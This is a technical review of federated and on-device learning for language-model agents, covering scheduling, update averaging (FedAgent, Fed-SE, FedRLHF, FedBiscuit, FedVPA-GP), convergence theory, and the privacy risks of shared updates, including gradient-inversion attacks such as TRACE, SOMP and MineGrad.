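$$\hat m+M_{reserve}\le M_{free}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat y+\delta\le W$$

The first condition requires enough free memory for the piece (m̂) plus a reserve for unexpected requests. In the second, ŷ is the longest time for which the piece can't be interrupted, δ is a safety margin of 0.05 seconds, and W is the time the scheduler is allowed to risk. If a request arrives during training, the training stops at the next safe point and the model answers using the last finished adapter.

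Liu and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. When the system handled the user's requests first, 95% of them waited less than 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds when it ran jobs in order of arrival. It still completed 34 adapter updates. In a more conventional arrangement, which paused the model for about 12 seconds at a time to train it, the 95th-percentile wait was 8.4 seconds.

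In a separate test, making training interruptible cut the 95th-percentile wait from 4.1 to 2.7 seconds but reduced training steps per hour by 22%. Without any judging or training, the wait was about 0.002 seconds, and the judge alone raised it to 1.4 seconds. The scheduler therefore makes learning tolerable for someone waiting for an answer, but they would still notice the delay.

Each adapter update causes another delay. A language model saves intermediate results for text it has already processed in a *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation at every turn. Those results depend on the model's weights, so the old cache no longer matches the adapter after an update. Reusing it would mix calculations from two different models, so the conversation has to be processed again.

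LOCAL labels each cache entry with the text it covers, its context (such as the agent's role), the adapter and the adapter's version number, and reuses an entry only if all four match. When a new adapter is ready, LOCAL keeps using the old one until it has recomputed the cache entries for the most frequently used text, which it does in idle moments. This reduced the average time to process the first request after an update from 1.06 to 0.79 seconds, and the time for the slowest 1% fell by a similar proportion. When several agents share a conversation, LOCAL can also prepare the text for the next agent in advance, which cut the average wait for the first word of an answer from 0.71 to 0.44 seconds.

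All these gains are in speed. Liu and colleagues used task success only to check that the runs completed, and they don't claim that the agent improved. LOCAL shows that one consumer machine can serve a user, judge the results and update an adapter in the same session. It is still unknown whether 34 updates from such a session make a better assistant.

### What operating systems still prevent

Geyko and colleagues had to keep their training app open with the screen on for the whole run, because iOS cut off its access to the graphics processor within seconds of the app leaving the foreground. Apple's *BGProcessingTask* documentation describes a background mode for long jobs, but these run for minutes and only while the device is idle. iOS ends them when the user starts using the phone. The 80-second training step would fit into that time if background jobs could use the graphics processor.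 An interruption would lose little work, since the adapter's state is only a few megabytes and the app could save it after every step.

Apps also get poor information about heat. After an hour of training, the iPhone recovered 95% of its lost speed within six minutes of stopping, but iOS's heat indicator took 26 minutes to return to normal. Geyko and colleagues didn't test Android, which gives apps a forecast of how close the phone is to overheating and lets them keep running after the user switches to another app. They recommend that operating systems allow training while a phone is charging with its screen off, much as Google already does for its keyboard. That would avoid draining the battery, and training while plugged in was only 5 to 10% slower.

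### What one user's data cannot teach

Better operating systems would not give a phone more experience to learn from. In the movie-tagging test, the 12-point gain came mostly from users with long histories, who also supplied more of the test questions. Averaged per user, the gain was only 2.7 points. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. A household that orders groceries once a week would need almost two years to reach 100 orders, and its orders would not come with right answers, as the test records did.

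Other people's data helped the typical user more. In a related test, the unadapted model tagged movies with 27.8% accuracy when given four of the user's past choices. With an adapter trained on many other people's data, accuracy was 46.8% for users outside the training data, without any of their past choices.

For an agent that acts, the gap is likely to be widest for rare events. Suppose a shop's payment page fails once in every thousand orders and leads a careless agent to pay twice. A household that orders once a week would encounter this about once in 19 years, while a thousand such households would together encounter it about once a week. Their phones could pool what they learned by sending adapter updates of a few megabytes, though even these can leak private data.

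## Combining what many devices learn into one policy

To pool experience from many phones, the server must merge their separately trained policies into one that still works. The usual method is to average the policies' parameters, but it is not obvious that this works for agents. If one phone has learned to use the cheapest shop and another the fastest, the averaged policy may do neither well. FedAgent is the most direct test so far of averaging with language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning.

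### One round of FedAgent

At the start of round *t*, the server picks M clients at random and sends each of them the current policy, θ_t. Each client runs the policy on a batch of its own tasks, computes a policy gradient *g* from the resulting trajectories using GRPO, and changes its copy of the policy:

$$\theta_{k,i+1}=\theta_{k,i}+\eta\,g_{k,i}$$

Here *k* identifies the client, *i* counts its steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The client repeats this τ times. It has to collect new trajectories at every step because its policy has just changed. The client then returns its policy, and the server averages:

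$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}\theta_{k,\tau}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}(\theta_{k,\tau}-\theta_t)$$

If a parameter starts at 0.50 and two clients return 0.56 and 0.48, its new value is 0.52. The two forms of the equation are equal, so a client can send either its whole policy or only the change. Every selected client, including a malicious one, has the same weight, so some systems replace the mean with a more robust rule such as the median.

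Clients communicate less if they take several training steps between averages. A policy with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB, which each client would have to download and upload in every round. Sending only adapters reduces this to megabytes.

### Results in a simulated shop and household

Chen and colleagues tested FedAgent in two existing simulators. WebShop simulates an online shop with 1.1 million products and 12,000 shopping instructions. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, with 3,827 tasks such as cooling an object and putting it away. The researchers divided each set of tasks among 100 simulated clients. Each client had 100 tasks, and some tasks went to more than one client. Two clients took part in each of 70 rounds, and each made three passes, or *epochs*, of 64 randomly drawn tasks.

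They compared the result with a central learner that had every task, and with three learners that each had only one client's tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Simulator and model | Single clients | Central training | FedAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, Qwen 1.5B | 29.7–45.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |
| Household, Qwen 3B | 28.2–31.3 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| Household, Llama 3B | 29.7–38.1 | 54.9 | 61.2 |
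| Household, Qwen 7B | 35.7–42.1 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Shop, Qwen 1.5B | 47.7–57.0 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| Shop, Qwen 3B | 55.0–59.3 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Shop, Llama 3B | 50.5–55.7 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 33.6–49.2 | 64.7 | 68.9 |

FedAgent beat the single clients in every row, often by a wide margin on the household tasks. A single client had to reuse each of its 100 tasks about 134 times, so it probably overfit to them.

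The comparison with central training is closer. For the 7B model on household tasks, the gap of 2.2 points is smaller than the variation between the three runs of each method. Differences on individual task types are larger and go in both directions. The federated agent completed 86.7% of cooling tasks, compared with 63.2% for the central one, but 56.0% of cleaning tasks, compared with 71.5%. For the 1.5B model, the lead is 12.5 points, but Chen and colleagues describe the training curves of both methods as ending near 50%.

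FedAgent also drew more tasks than the central learner, nearly 27,000 compared with 13,440, because both methods ran for 210 epochs but FedAgent had two clients training at once. The results therefore show that averaging did little damage, but not that it is as efficient as central training.

With two of the 100 clients chosen at random in each of 70 rounds, about a quarter would never take part. It is encouraging that the agent still did well on tasks in general after learning from only some of the clients, but the experiment does not show what happens when hundreds of phones train in the same round, as they do for Google's keyboard.

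The experiments ran on data-centre processors, so they did not involve phones overheating or losing their connection. A program decided whether each task had succeeded, so the system did not have to interpret user reactions. Chen and colleagues say FedAgent protects privacy because only parameters leave the client, but they ran no privacy or attack tests. They did not try to reconstruct a client's tasks from its update, add protective noise or include a malicious client.

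### Three ways in which clients differ

Real households want different things from an agent, so their updates may pull the shared policy in different directions. Chen and colleagues defined three kinds of difference, or *heterogeneity*, and varied each separately using the 1.5B model.

*Preference heterogeneity* means that clients have different mixtures of tasks. To create it, the researchers started with each category's share of all tasks, added random noise to its log-odds, and drew each client's tasks from the resulting mixture. They compared two settings of ω, the parameter that controls the size of the noise: 0.1 and 0.9. The shop has five categories, including groceries and electronics. If each starts at 20%, raising groceries by one standard deviation of noise gives a client 22% groceries at ω = 0.1 and 38% at ω = 0.9. So even the stronger setting, which the researchers call extremely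 high, leaves most clients with a fairly broad mixture.

*Coverage heterogeneity* means that some clients have many more distinct tasks than others. The researchers drew each client's number of tasks from a beta distribution, keeping the average fixed. In one setting, nearly all clients had about the average number, while in the other, most had either very few or very many. Every client still drew 64 tasks per epoch, so those with few tasks repeated them more often.

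*Hardness heterogeneity* means that some clients have harder tasks than others. The researchers used an already trained model to sort tasks into those it could complete and those it could not. They then varied how evenly the solvable tasks were spread across clients and filled the remaining places with unsolvable ones. At the most uneven setting, some clients had almost only unsolvable tasks.

None of the three made much difference, and success generally reached 50 to 60% by the end of training in both simulators. One likely reason hardness mattered little is that GRPO learns nothing from tasks that always fail, so a client with impossible tasks returns a policy close to the one it received. This slows the combined policy's progress but does not push it in the wrong direction.

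These tests leave out the most difficult kind of disagreement, where one user wants the cheapest delivery and another wants the fastest, or where users set different limits on what the agent can risk. A client that mostly buys electronics and a client that mostly buys clothes both want the item they asked for, and WebShop scores them by the same rule. All the shoppers also used the same shop. *Federated Agent Optimization*, a survey by Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), reports that agents trained by federated reinforcement learning tolerate differences in tasks but not in how the environment responds to an action. For example, pressing "back" might keep the basket in one grocery app and empty it in another.

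An average can also hide clients who lose out. Yang and colleagues define a client's *collaboration gain* as its agent's performance on its own tasks, minus the performance it would have reached by training alone. They propose that a client should accept something shared only if tests on its own held-out tasks show a large enough improvement. Their formula for a single shared item requires a measured gain of at least 2e, where

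$$e=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2+\ln(1/\eta_0)}{2n}}$$

Here n is the number of held-out tasks and η₀ is the accepted chance of being wrong. To confirm an improvement of 10 percentage points with a 5% chance of error, a client would need about 880 tasks, which would take 17 years to collect from weekly grocery orders. The formula is deliberately cautious, but even a much looser test would need more tasks than most households have, so they would have to trust the operator's averages.

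### When more clients speed up learning

A gradient computed from a few trajectories is noisy. If K clients have the same tasks and gather trajectories independently, the mean of their gradients has 1/K the variance of one client's gradient. In the best case, which researchers call *linear speed-up*, each of 100 phones therefore needs only a hundredth as many attempts as a phone training alone.

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, give a theorem of this kind for a system in which every client takes part in every round. Each client's reward is

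$$R_k=R_k^0+\lambda H_k$$

where R⁰ comes from the task, H is the user's feedback, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. After T rounds, their bound on how far the shared policy falls short of the best one is

$$\frac{L}{\mu T}\,\Delta_0+\frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K}+\frac{L}{\mu}\,\lambda H_{\max}$$

Δ₀ is the shortfall at the start, G is the largest possible gradient, σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. More rounds shrink the part with T, and more clients shrink the part with K. Neither shrinks the part with λ, which grows with the weight given to personal feedback. For a given accuracy, the number of samples each client needs is proportional to 1/K.

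The remaining constant, μ, comes from assuming that a policy far from the best always has a large gradient, so training cannot get stuck. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning. It fits language-model agents poorly, because an agent that nearly always fails has almost no gradient.

Differences between clients reduce the gain by causing *drift*, in which clients' policies move apart while they train separately. Fan and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between a client's policy and the shared one by η²τ²(G²+σ²), where τ is the number of local steps, so a client can move twice as far away when τ doubles.

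For example, suppose one parameter, θ, sets how strongly the agent favours fast delivery. One household prefers θ = 0 and has a loss of θ². Another prefers θ = 1 and has a loss of 3(θ−1)², so it minds more when the agent moves away from its preference. The best compromise is 0.75, with a combined loss of 0.75. If the server averages after every small step, the second household's stronger gradient pulls the policy to that compromise. If both phones train until their own users are fully satisfied, they return 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, with a combined loss of 1. This average ignores the second household's stronger preference, and adding a hundred households of each type would not change it.

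The theorem understates the harm from drift. It limits drift by making each step smaller as the number of steps grows (η = 1/Lτ), and its bound implies that any remaining harm disappears as clients are added. In the example, though, many small steps at that learning rate settle at 0.69 however many households take part. The extra loss is only about 2% here, but adding clients removes noise, not this error, which comes from averaging policies that have already moved towards different goals.

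Algorithms can correct for drift, and differences between clients sometimes help. Chen and colleagues review an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that uses momentum, a running average of past updates, and converges however much the clients' environments differ. They also describe a result by Woo and colleagues that differences between clients help exploration in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. If one household's agent tries the corner shop and another's tries the supermarket, together they gather evidence that neither would have alone. These proofs concern much simpler learners than language models, and Chen and colleagues do not prove that FedAgent itself converges.

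Their experiments do not follow the simple theory closely either. Five epochs of local training per round worked better than one, although more local training should increase drift. Using five epochs also reduces the communication needed for the same amount of training from 210 rounds to 42. In the household, two clients per round did better than one or four, although more clients should reduce noise and four gathered twice as much experience as two. Giving each client 500 or 1,000 tasks instead of 100 changed little. The researchers used only the smallest model for these comparisons, so the best settings may differ for larger ones.

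### Other things that clients can share

FedAgent's clients train and return the whole policy, but they could share something smaller or more specialised. In *Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), clients share adapters trained only on successful attempts. In FedRLHF, they share policies trained on private feedback. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a method, FedBis and FedBiscuit, in which clients share a model that picks the better of two answers. FedVPA-GP, from *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), adds a short numerical description of each user's preferences.

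| System | What the client trains | What the client sends | What the server trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-SE | An adapter that imitates successful attempts | The adapter, about 76 MB | Nothing |
| FedRLHF | A policy, guided by private feedback | The change to the policy | Nothing |
| FedBis | A selector that picks the better answer | The selector's adapter | The language model |
| FedBiscuit | One of several selectors | The selector's adapter and its error on each selector | The language model |
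| FedVPA-GP | A selector and a description of the user | The selector's parameters and a 256-byte summary of the user | The language model, adjusted to the description |

### Learning only from successes

In Fed-SE, each client runs the current policy, discards failed attempts and adds the successful ones to a growing store. It then trains its adapter to imitate everything in the store. With rewards of 1 and 0, this resembles the policy gradient with the reference level b set to 0, since failures then contribute nothing. Imitation makes training more stable by avoiding much of the noise in ordinary policy gradients, but it gives the agent no direct signal to avoid what went wrong.

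Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 20 rounds across five very different environments: an online shop, a maze, the word game Wordle, a crafting game and a grid world with spoken-style instructions. Fed-SE's average success rate was 66%, compared with 56% for ordinary federated learning on a fixed set of demonstrations, 53% for training separately on those demonstrations and 49% for pooling them centrally.

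Most of Fed-SE's advantage probably comes from practice, since the three alternatives never made attempts of their own. With all five environments counted equally, average success was 39% for separate training on demonstrations, 45% for federated training on demonstrations, and 61% for Fed-SE. Sharing alone accounts for the rise from 39% to 45%. The researchers did not test an agent that practised alone, so the value of sharing successes is still uncertain. In the maze, Fed-SE reached 80%, compared with 28% for ordinary federated learning, but in Wordle both scored 16%, and in the shop separate training did slightly better than Fed-SE.

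In further tests, average success fell to 40.5% when clients also imitated their failures, and success in Wordle dropped to zero after round 8. When the server gave more weight to clients with more successes, the average fell to 59.8%, because easy environments produce many successes and came to dominate the policy. An operator who weights households by the number of errands completed could run into the same problem.

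Averaging adapters has a mathematical flaw too. The server averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, but the product of two averages is not the average of the products BA. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, one client might have B = 1 and A = 1 while another has B = -1 and A = -1. Both clients have learned the same change, +1, but A and B each average to 0, so the server loses it. Losing the whole change is unlikely when clients start each round from the same adapter, but smaller errors are normal. One remedy, which the FedAgent researchers mention in their review, is to fix A for everyone and train only B. The average is then exact, and each client sends half as much.

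### Training on private feedback

In FedRLHF, each user's feedback stays on the client, where it adjusts the reward. The client trains its policy on that reward and sends the server only the change in the policy. The server sends every client the same averaged policy at the start of the next round, so a user keeps a personal version only if the client saves one.

Fan and colleagues tested this with MovieLens film ratings from ten people. A program generated the feedback by comparing each prediction with the person's real rating and labelling it too high, too low or about right. Over five rounds, the accuracy of predicting whether someone would give a film at least four stars rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. But the correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 for one user to 0.61 for another, so the shared model barely captured some people's taste.

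In a second test, five clients trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for the user, and each client gave it a different weight, from 0.1 to 0.9. The average reward rose from 0.52 to 0.68 and overtook that of central training after about 1,500 samples. This was a single run, so the lead over central training may be due to chance. Clients with higher weights moved further towards the classifier's preferences, as intended. Neither test included an agent carrying out a multi-step task or a person giving feedback during training.

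### Sharing a judge of answers

In FedBis, users' devices train a small model, the *selector*, to recognise good answers instead of training a large language model to write them, which would take more computation. Each device stores pairs of answers with the user's choice between them, and trains the selector to predict that choice. Each pair appears in both orders so that the selector can't simply learn to prefer the first answer. The server averages the devices' selectors, writes new pairs of answers with its own language model, and labels them with the shared selector. It then trains the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

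Wu and colleagues tested FedBis on summaries of Reddit posts. They used choices collected earlier from paid labellers and treated each of 53 labellers as a client. Before training, another language model rated a two-billion-parameter model's summaries above human-written ones 67% of the time. This figure rose to 87% after training with a selector of only half a billion parameters, but fell to 49% after training the language model directly on the clients' pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO works best on answers similar to the model's own, like those in the server's newly written pairs.

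A single selector has to learn one set of preferences for all users, and the language model may learn to exploit its mistakes. FedBiscuit therefore trains three or five selectors. At intervals, every client receives all the selectors and reports how well each predicts its user's choices. The server uses these reports to divide the clients into groups of equal size, and each group trains its own selector. The server labels new answers by a majority vote of the selectors.

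The benefit of using three selectors instead of one depended on the task and on the model used as selector. For summaries, three selectors did worse than one when each had half a billion parameters (78% against 87%), but better when each had two billion (84% against 77%). Wu and colleagues point out that the labellers had met regularly to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for the groups to capture, but this does not explain why the result reversed. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions, using 200 artificial clients made from Reddit votes. With one selector, the model beat GPT-4 in 5.25% of comparisons, and with three it did so in 5.63%, a difference about as large as the error margin.

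### When users want opposite things

A majority vote still produces a single policy, so if two-thirds of users like long explanations, the others get them too. Koo and colleagues tested a sharper conflict by giving half of the clients only judgements about which answer was more helpful and the other half only judgements about which was more harmless.

FedVPA-GP represents each user with a vector *z* of 32 numbers, which the client infers from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. One user makes too few choices for a good estimate, so the server also sends summaries of other participants, and the client learns which of them resemble its own user. The server groups users with similar summaries, and an extra training loss pushes the groups apart. After federated training, the server trains one language model that takes *z* as an additional input, so it can answer different users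 differently.

GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained one. With a two-billion-parameter model and 100 clients, the model trained with FedVPA-GP won 60.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 92.5% on harmlessness, while the one trained with FedBiscuit won 43.4% and 76.1%. In a test with 20 clients, FedVPA-GP did almost as well for the ten it had not trained on, at 63.2% and 91.2%, after inferring their *z* from their stored choices. It also kept its lead when only a fifth of the clients belonged to one of the groups.

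These are large gains, but the published formula does not fully explain them. The selector's score for a pair of answers is

$$\text{score}(s_A,s_B\mid z)=\text{base}(s_A,s_B)+f(z)$$

The personal part, f(z), depends on the user but not on the two answers, so for a given user it always favours the answer in the same position. It can't by itself make the selector prefer the helpful answer for one user and the harmless answer for another. The results may still hold, because the server's language model receives *z* separately and the code may differ from the formula. Another team should reproduce them before an operator relies on the method. Helpful and harmless are also only two groups, whereas real users disagree about many things at once.

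The personal summary adds 256 bytes to an update of several megabytes, but it describes what the user likes. The server uses each summary to work out the user's group, then sends the summaries to the clients chosen for the next round.

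## What a shared update reveals about its user

In FedVPA-GP, each client deliberately sends the server a short description of its user. Ordinary updates also reveal information about users, though unintentionally, because a phone calculates its update from private data. A server that knows how the update was calculated can sometimes work backwards to recover that data.

Suppose a very small model predicts how satisfied a user will be with a basket by multiplying the quantity of each item by a weight and adding the results to a constant. For a basket of two boxes of eggs, no oat milk and one tin of infant formula, or (2, 0, 1), the prediction is 0.3 too high. With a standard loss, the gradient for each weight is the error times the quantity of that item, which gives (0.6, 0, 0.3). The gradient for the constant is the error itself, 0.3. Dividing the weight gradients by the constant's gradient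 recovers the exact basket, (2, 0, 1).

If the phone adds up the gradients of several baskets before sending them, the division gives only a mixture of the baskets. An update's privacy depends largely on how well an attacker can separate such mixtures.

### Guessing the data and checking the guess

A network with many layers rarely allows such a simple division, so attackers use *gradient inversion*. The attacker starts with a guess at the private data, often random noise, and calculates the gradient that the guess would have produced. It then adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the real one, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for

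$$\min_{\tilde x,\,\tilde u}\ \lVert G(\tilde x,\tilde u)-g\rVert^2$$

Here g is the gradient the client sent, x̃ is the guessed input, ũ is the guessed training signal (such as a reward), and G is the gradient these guesses would produce. To calculate G, the attacker needs the model and the training rule. The server has both because it sends them to the clients.

In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) tried to recover data from the gradients of simulated robots that move around a room to get a clear view of an object. They correctly identified the robot's action from each of 240 gradients. They also reconstructed colour images of the rooms, which they judged recognisable to humans. The conditions were easy because each gradient came from a single step and the network was untrained.

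### Many guesses fit the same update

A guess can match the gradient perfectly and still be wrong. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in agents that learn a *value function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. Training moves each estimate towards a target y, and the gradient is

$$\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)\,\nabla Q(s,a),\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

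where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The reward and the next state affect the gradient only through the single number y. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a worthless state gives y = 1, but so does a reward of 0.1 followed by a state worth 1. An attacker who only matches gradients may therefore settle on something impossible, such as an agent that taps "add milk" and lands on a delivery receipt.

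He and Anle's attack, RGIA, penalizes each kind of implausible guess. One penalty grows as the guessed state moves away from typical states, and another applies when the guessed reward is outside the possible range. The third grows with the distance between the guessed next state and the next state that a model of the environment predicts. These penalties require some knowledge of the environment, so He and Anle gave the attacker a data sample equal in size to 0.3% of the training set.

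They then ran the attack from ten random starting points for each gradient. The penalties reduced the average distance between the reconstructed states by 62% in the video game Breakout, 55% in another game, Seaquest, and 19% for a simulated four-legged robot. Similar reconstructions can still be wrong, because a penalty that pulls every guess towards a typical state also makes the guesses similar to each other. But the penalty on unusual states also improved accuracy in the game Pong, where the attack identified 93% of actions with all three penalties and 85% without that one. That penalty could still mislead an attacker about a user who does something unusual, which may be what the user most wants to hide.

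The attack quickly became harder as more steps were combined in one update. In Pong, reconstruction from one step took 44 seconds, while batches of more than three steps often produced only noise. The attack could still handle five steps from a simulated one-legged robot, whose state is a short list of numbers rather than an image.

FedAgent trains with GRPO, which has no value function, so it avoids this ambiguity. The reward still enters a GRPO update only as a multiplier, so it reveals little about what the user asked for. Most of the private information comes from the states and actions.

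### Rebuilding a walk through a home

An agent's successive observations resemble each other, which gives an attacker extra clues. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TRACE that uses these clues. The simulated agent walks through furnished rooms to a target point. At each step it sees a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and moves 25 centimetres forward, turns 15 degrees or tilts its camera 15 degrees. It sends the server a separate gradient for every step, in order.

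TRACE replaces the slow cycle of guessing and adjusting with a network trained to reconstruct images from gradients. To get training examples with known answers, the researchers ran the agent's policy in 108 rooms of their own and recorded the image, action and gradient at each step. The first part of the attacking network compresses each gradient into 1,024 numbers. The second, a transformer like those used in language models, combines these numbers with earlier gradients and the images already reconstructed. The third produces the new image and identifies the action.

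In 12 rooms that were not in the attacking network's training data, TRACE identified essentially every action and reconstructed the images at about 18.8 decibels (dB), taking 3 to 4.5 milliseconds per frame. Two older methods that guess and adjust took 31 to 76 seconds per frame and reached less than 10 dB. The operator must first train TRACE for 11 to 13 hours on six data-centre processors, but only once for each policy.

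The decibel figure is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared error of the pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). TRACE's MSE of 0.014 means a typical error of about 12% of that scale. A good compressed photograph usually scores above 30 dB, and the images that Li and colleagues called recognisable averaged 21 dB. TRACE's images score 18.8 dB and are 84 pixels across, so a viewer could probably make out the walls, the large furniture and the agent's route, but not small objects or writing. The images improve if the attacker already has recordings from the target rooms. TRACE reached 20.9 dB after further training on a tenth of the available trajectories from those rooms, and 23.8 dB with half of them.

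Earlier frames help because a camera that turns only 15 degrees still captures most of its previous view. A smaller version of TRACE reached 12.9 dB from a single frame, 18.7 dB from eight and 20.3 dB from 64. This comparison overstates the value of the sequence, because a rival attack that treats every frame separately reached 16.8 dB, about 2 dB less than TRACE.

Actions leak for a different reason. Bhujel and colleagues add up the gradients of the weights that lead to each possible action *k* in the policy's last layer. With no bonus for random behaviour in the loss, the sum is

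$$\sigma_k=A\,h\,\big(\pi_k-\mathbf{1}[k=a]\big)$$

A measures how much better the outcome was than expected, h is a positive number, π_k is the action's probability, and the last term is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent takes the second, and A times h is 1. The sums are then 0.5, -0.7 and 0.2, and only the chosen action has a negative sum. If the outcome is worse than expected, the signs flip and only the chosen action has a positive sum. The method fails if the policy gave the chosen action a probability of 1 or the outcome was exactly as expected, because every sum is then zero.

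### How much averaging protects the user

Bhujel and colleagues conclude that receiving an agent's gradients is "nearly equivalent to receiving the raw sensor stream". This claim is reasonable for the actions but overstated for the images, and it applies only when the server sees a separate gradient for each step. FedAgent's clients average over many attempts and train several times before sending anything, so the server does not receive these separate gradients.

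Bhujel and colleagues also tested a server that receives averages of consecutive steps. Since an average covers several actions, they measured how well the attack estimated each action's share, compared with assuming that all five actions were equally common. The table shows results for attackers trained specifically on the data they receive.

| What the server receives | Image fidelity | What it learns about actions |
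|---|---|---|
| A gradient for every step | 18.8 dB | Every action, in order |
| The average of four steps | 17.0 dB | Proportions, with 31% less error than the equal guess |
| The average of eight steps | 16.0 dB | Proportions, with 12% less error than the equal guess |

Averaging therefore hid the actions much better than the view. This makes sense because neighbouring frames look alike, while neighbouring actions may differ completely. However, the image scores cover only the last frame of each group, and the averages stayed in order.

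A client that updates its model several times before reporting gives the server a harder problem. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) writes the reported change after T steps as

$$w_0-w_T=\eta\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\nabla\ell(w_\tau)$$

The server has the starting weights w₀ and the final weights w_T, but not the ones in between. An attack that calculates all its gradients at w₀ therefore has a small error at every later step, and the error grows with T.

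Experiments mostly show that local training makes private data harder to reconstruct from a shared update, but it does not guarantee privacy. In *No More Guessing* (2026), an attack on income records became less accurate as clients did more local training, and it could also report records that did not exist. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested clients that trained adapters for image models on 16 private images each. Taking several local steps generally made reconstruction harder, but one attack, which used a generative image model, kept improving as the number of steps rose.

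Published attacks also tend to be tested on favourable cases. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) mostly used one image, one local step and targets chosen for their vulnerability, and it describes its results as a bound on leakage rather than an estimate of typical leakage. But some phones may come close to these conditions, since a household that orders groceries once a week may have only one errand to contribute.

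TRACE also assumes that the attacker has data from similar tasks, which an operator could easily collect by running its own agent in popular apps. The attack still reached 16.3 dB and identified every action when trained on only a tenth of its usual data and without the altered copies of images used in the main version. Finally, it assumes that the server can see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

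The attack could be harder on a phone agent than on a walking robot because one tap can replace the whole screen, so earlier frames may be less useful for predicting the next one. It could also be easier, because a shopping app looks much the same on everyone's phone, while living rooms vary. Size is a more definite obstacle, because TRACE's first layer needs 2,048 weights for every number in the gradient. That layer accounts for most of the 2.3 billion parameters in TRACE's main version, even though the policy it attacks has fewer than a million. Bhujel and colleagues did not test anything near the size of a modern language model.

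### Recovering text from a language model's update

Text is vulnerable in a way that images are not, because its tokens come from a known list. A language model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient of its first layer is a sum of terms built from the vectors of the tokens in the training text. An attacker can therefore test which tokens are compatible with the gradient instead of searching through every possible input. An earlier attack, DAGER, recovered whole texts this way, but it worked poorly when an update combined several long ones.

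The attack in *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) handles such mixtures in three stages. It first shortlists tokens that fit the gradient, using separate evidence from each of the layer's parallel parts, called attention heads. It then assembles the tokens into candidate sentences, favouring fluent ones. Finally, it calculates each candidate's gradient and selects a small set whose gradients add up to the one the client sent. This last stage separates the texts, and removing it reduced performance more than any other change.

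Li and Li tested SOMP on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using GPT-J, an older language model with six billion parameters. A score of 100 means perfect recovery.

| Reviews combined in one update | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L in their main results, but label the figures for four and eight reviews ROUGE-2 in the appendix. Both scores rise when more words are recovered in the right order, so the comparison between the attacks is valid under either label. SOMP still recovered meaningful text from 128 reviews at once. With the much smaller GPT-2, an attack on 16 reviews took between 11 and 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Combining a few texts therefore provides little protection, and the arithmetic is the same whether 16 texts come from one phone or one each from 16 phones.

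Taking several local steps before sharing an update also gave users little protection. In a test with GPT-2 and short film reviews, SOMP recovered about 99% of the words after clients made two passes over their data and 95% after 10 or 20 passes. With a learning rate a tenth as large, it recovered 99.8% after 10 passes. A small learning rate keeps the client's model close to the one the server sent, so the server's calculations remain nearly correct.

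Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to attack in this way. Li and Li's clients train on the same reviews in every pass, so their updates repeat the same signal, while FedAgent's clients make new attempts after every step. A phone agent's trajectories are also much longer than reviews. But much of their text comes from the app, and an operator who can predict that text might isolate the user's own words more easily. Li and Li tested only supervised training, so none of these effects has been measured.

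### When the server tampers with the model

SOMP requires the gradients of the base model's first-layer weights, which a client that trains only an adapter does not send. A rank-4 adapter gives the server only four gradient vectors per matrix. DAGER works on adapters only if the whole batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is usually between 1 and 64. Adapters therefore offer real protection from a server that follows the protocol.

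A malicious server can get around this protection by changing what it sends. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes a server that gives clients a corrupted language model and a corrupted adapter. The corrupted model passes the text's words through its layers almost unchanged and marks each position so strongly that one word dominates each column of the adapter's gradient. The server can then recover the words with simple arithmetic. Several layers have adapters, and each can reveal different words, so the server can recover more than a handful of words even when the adapters' rank is low.

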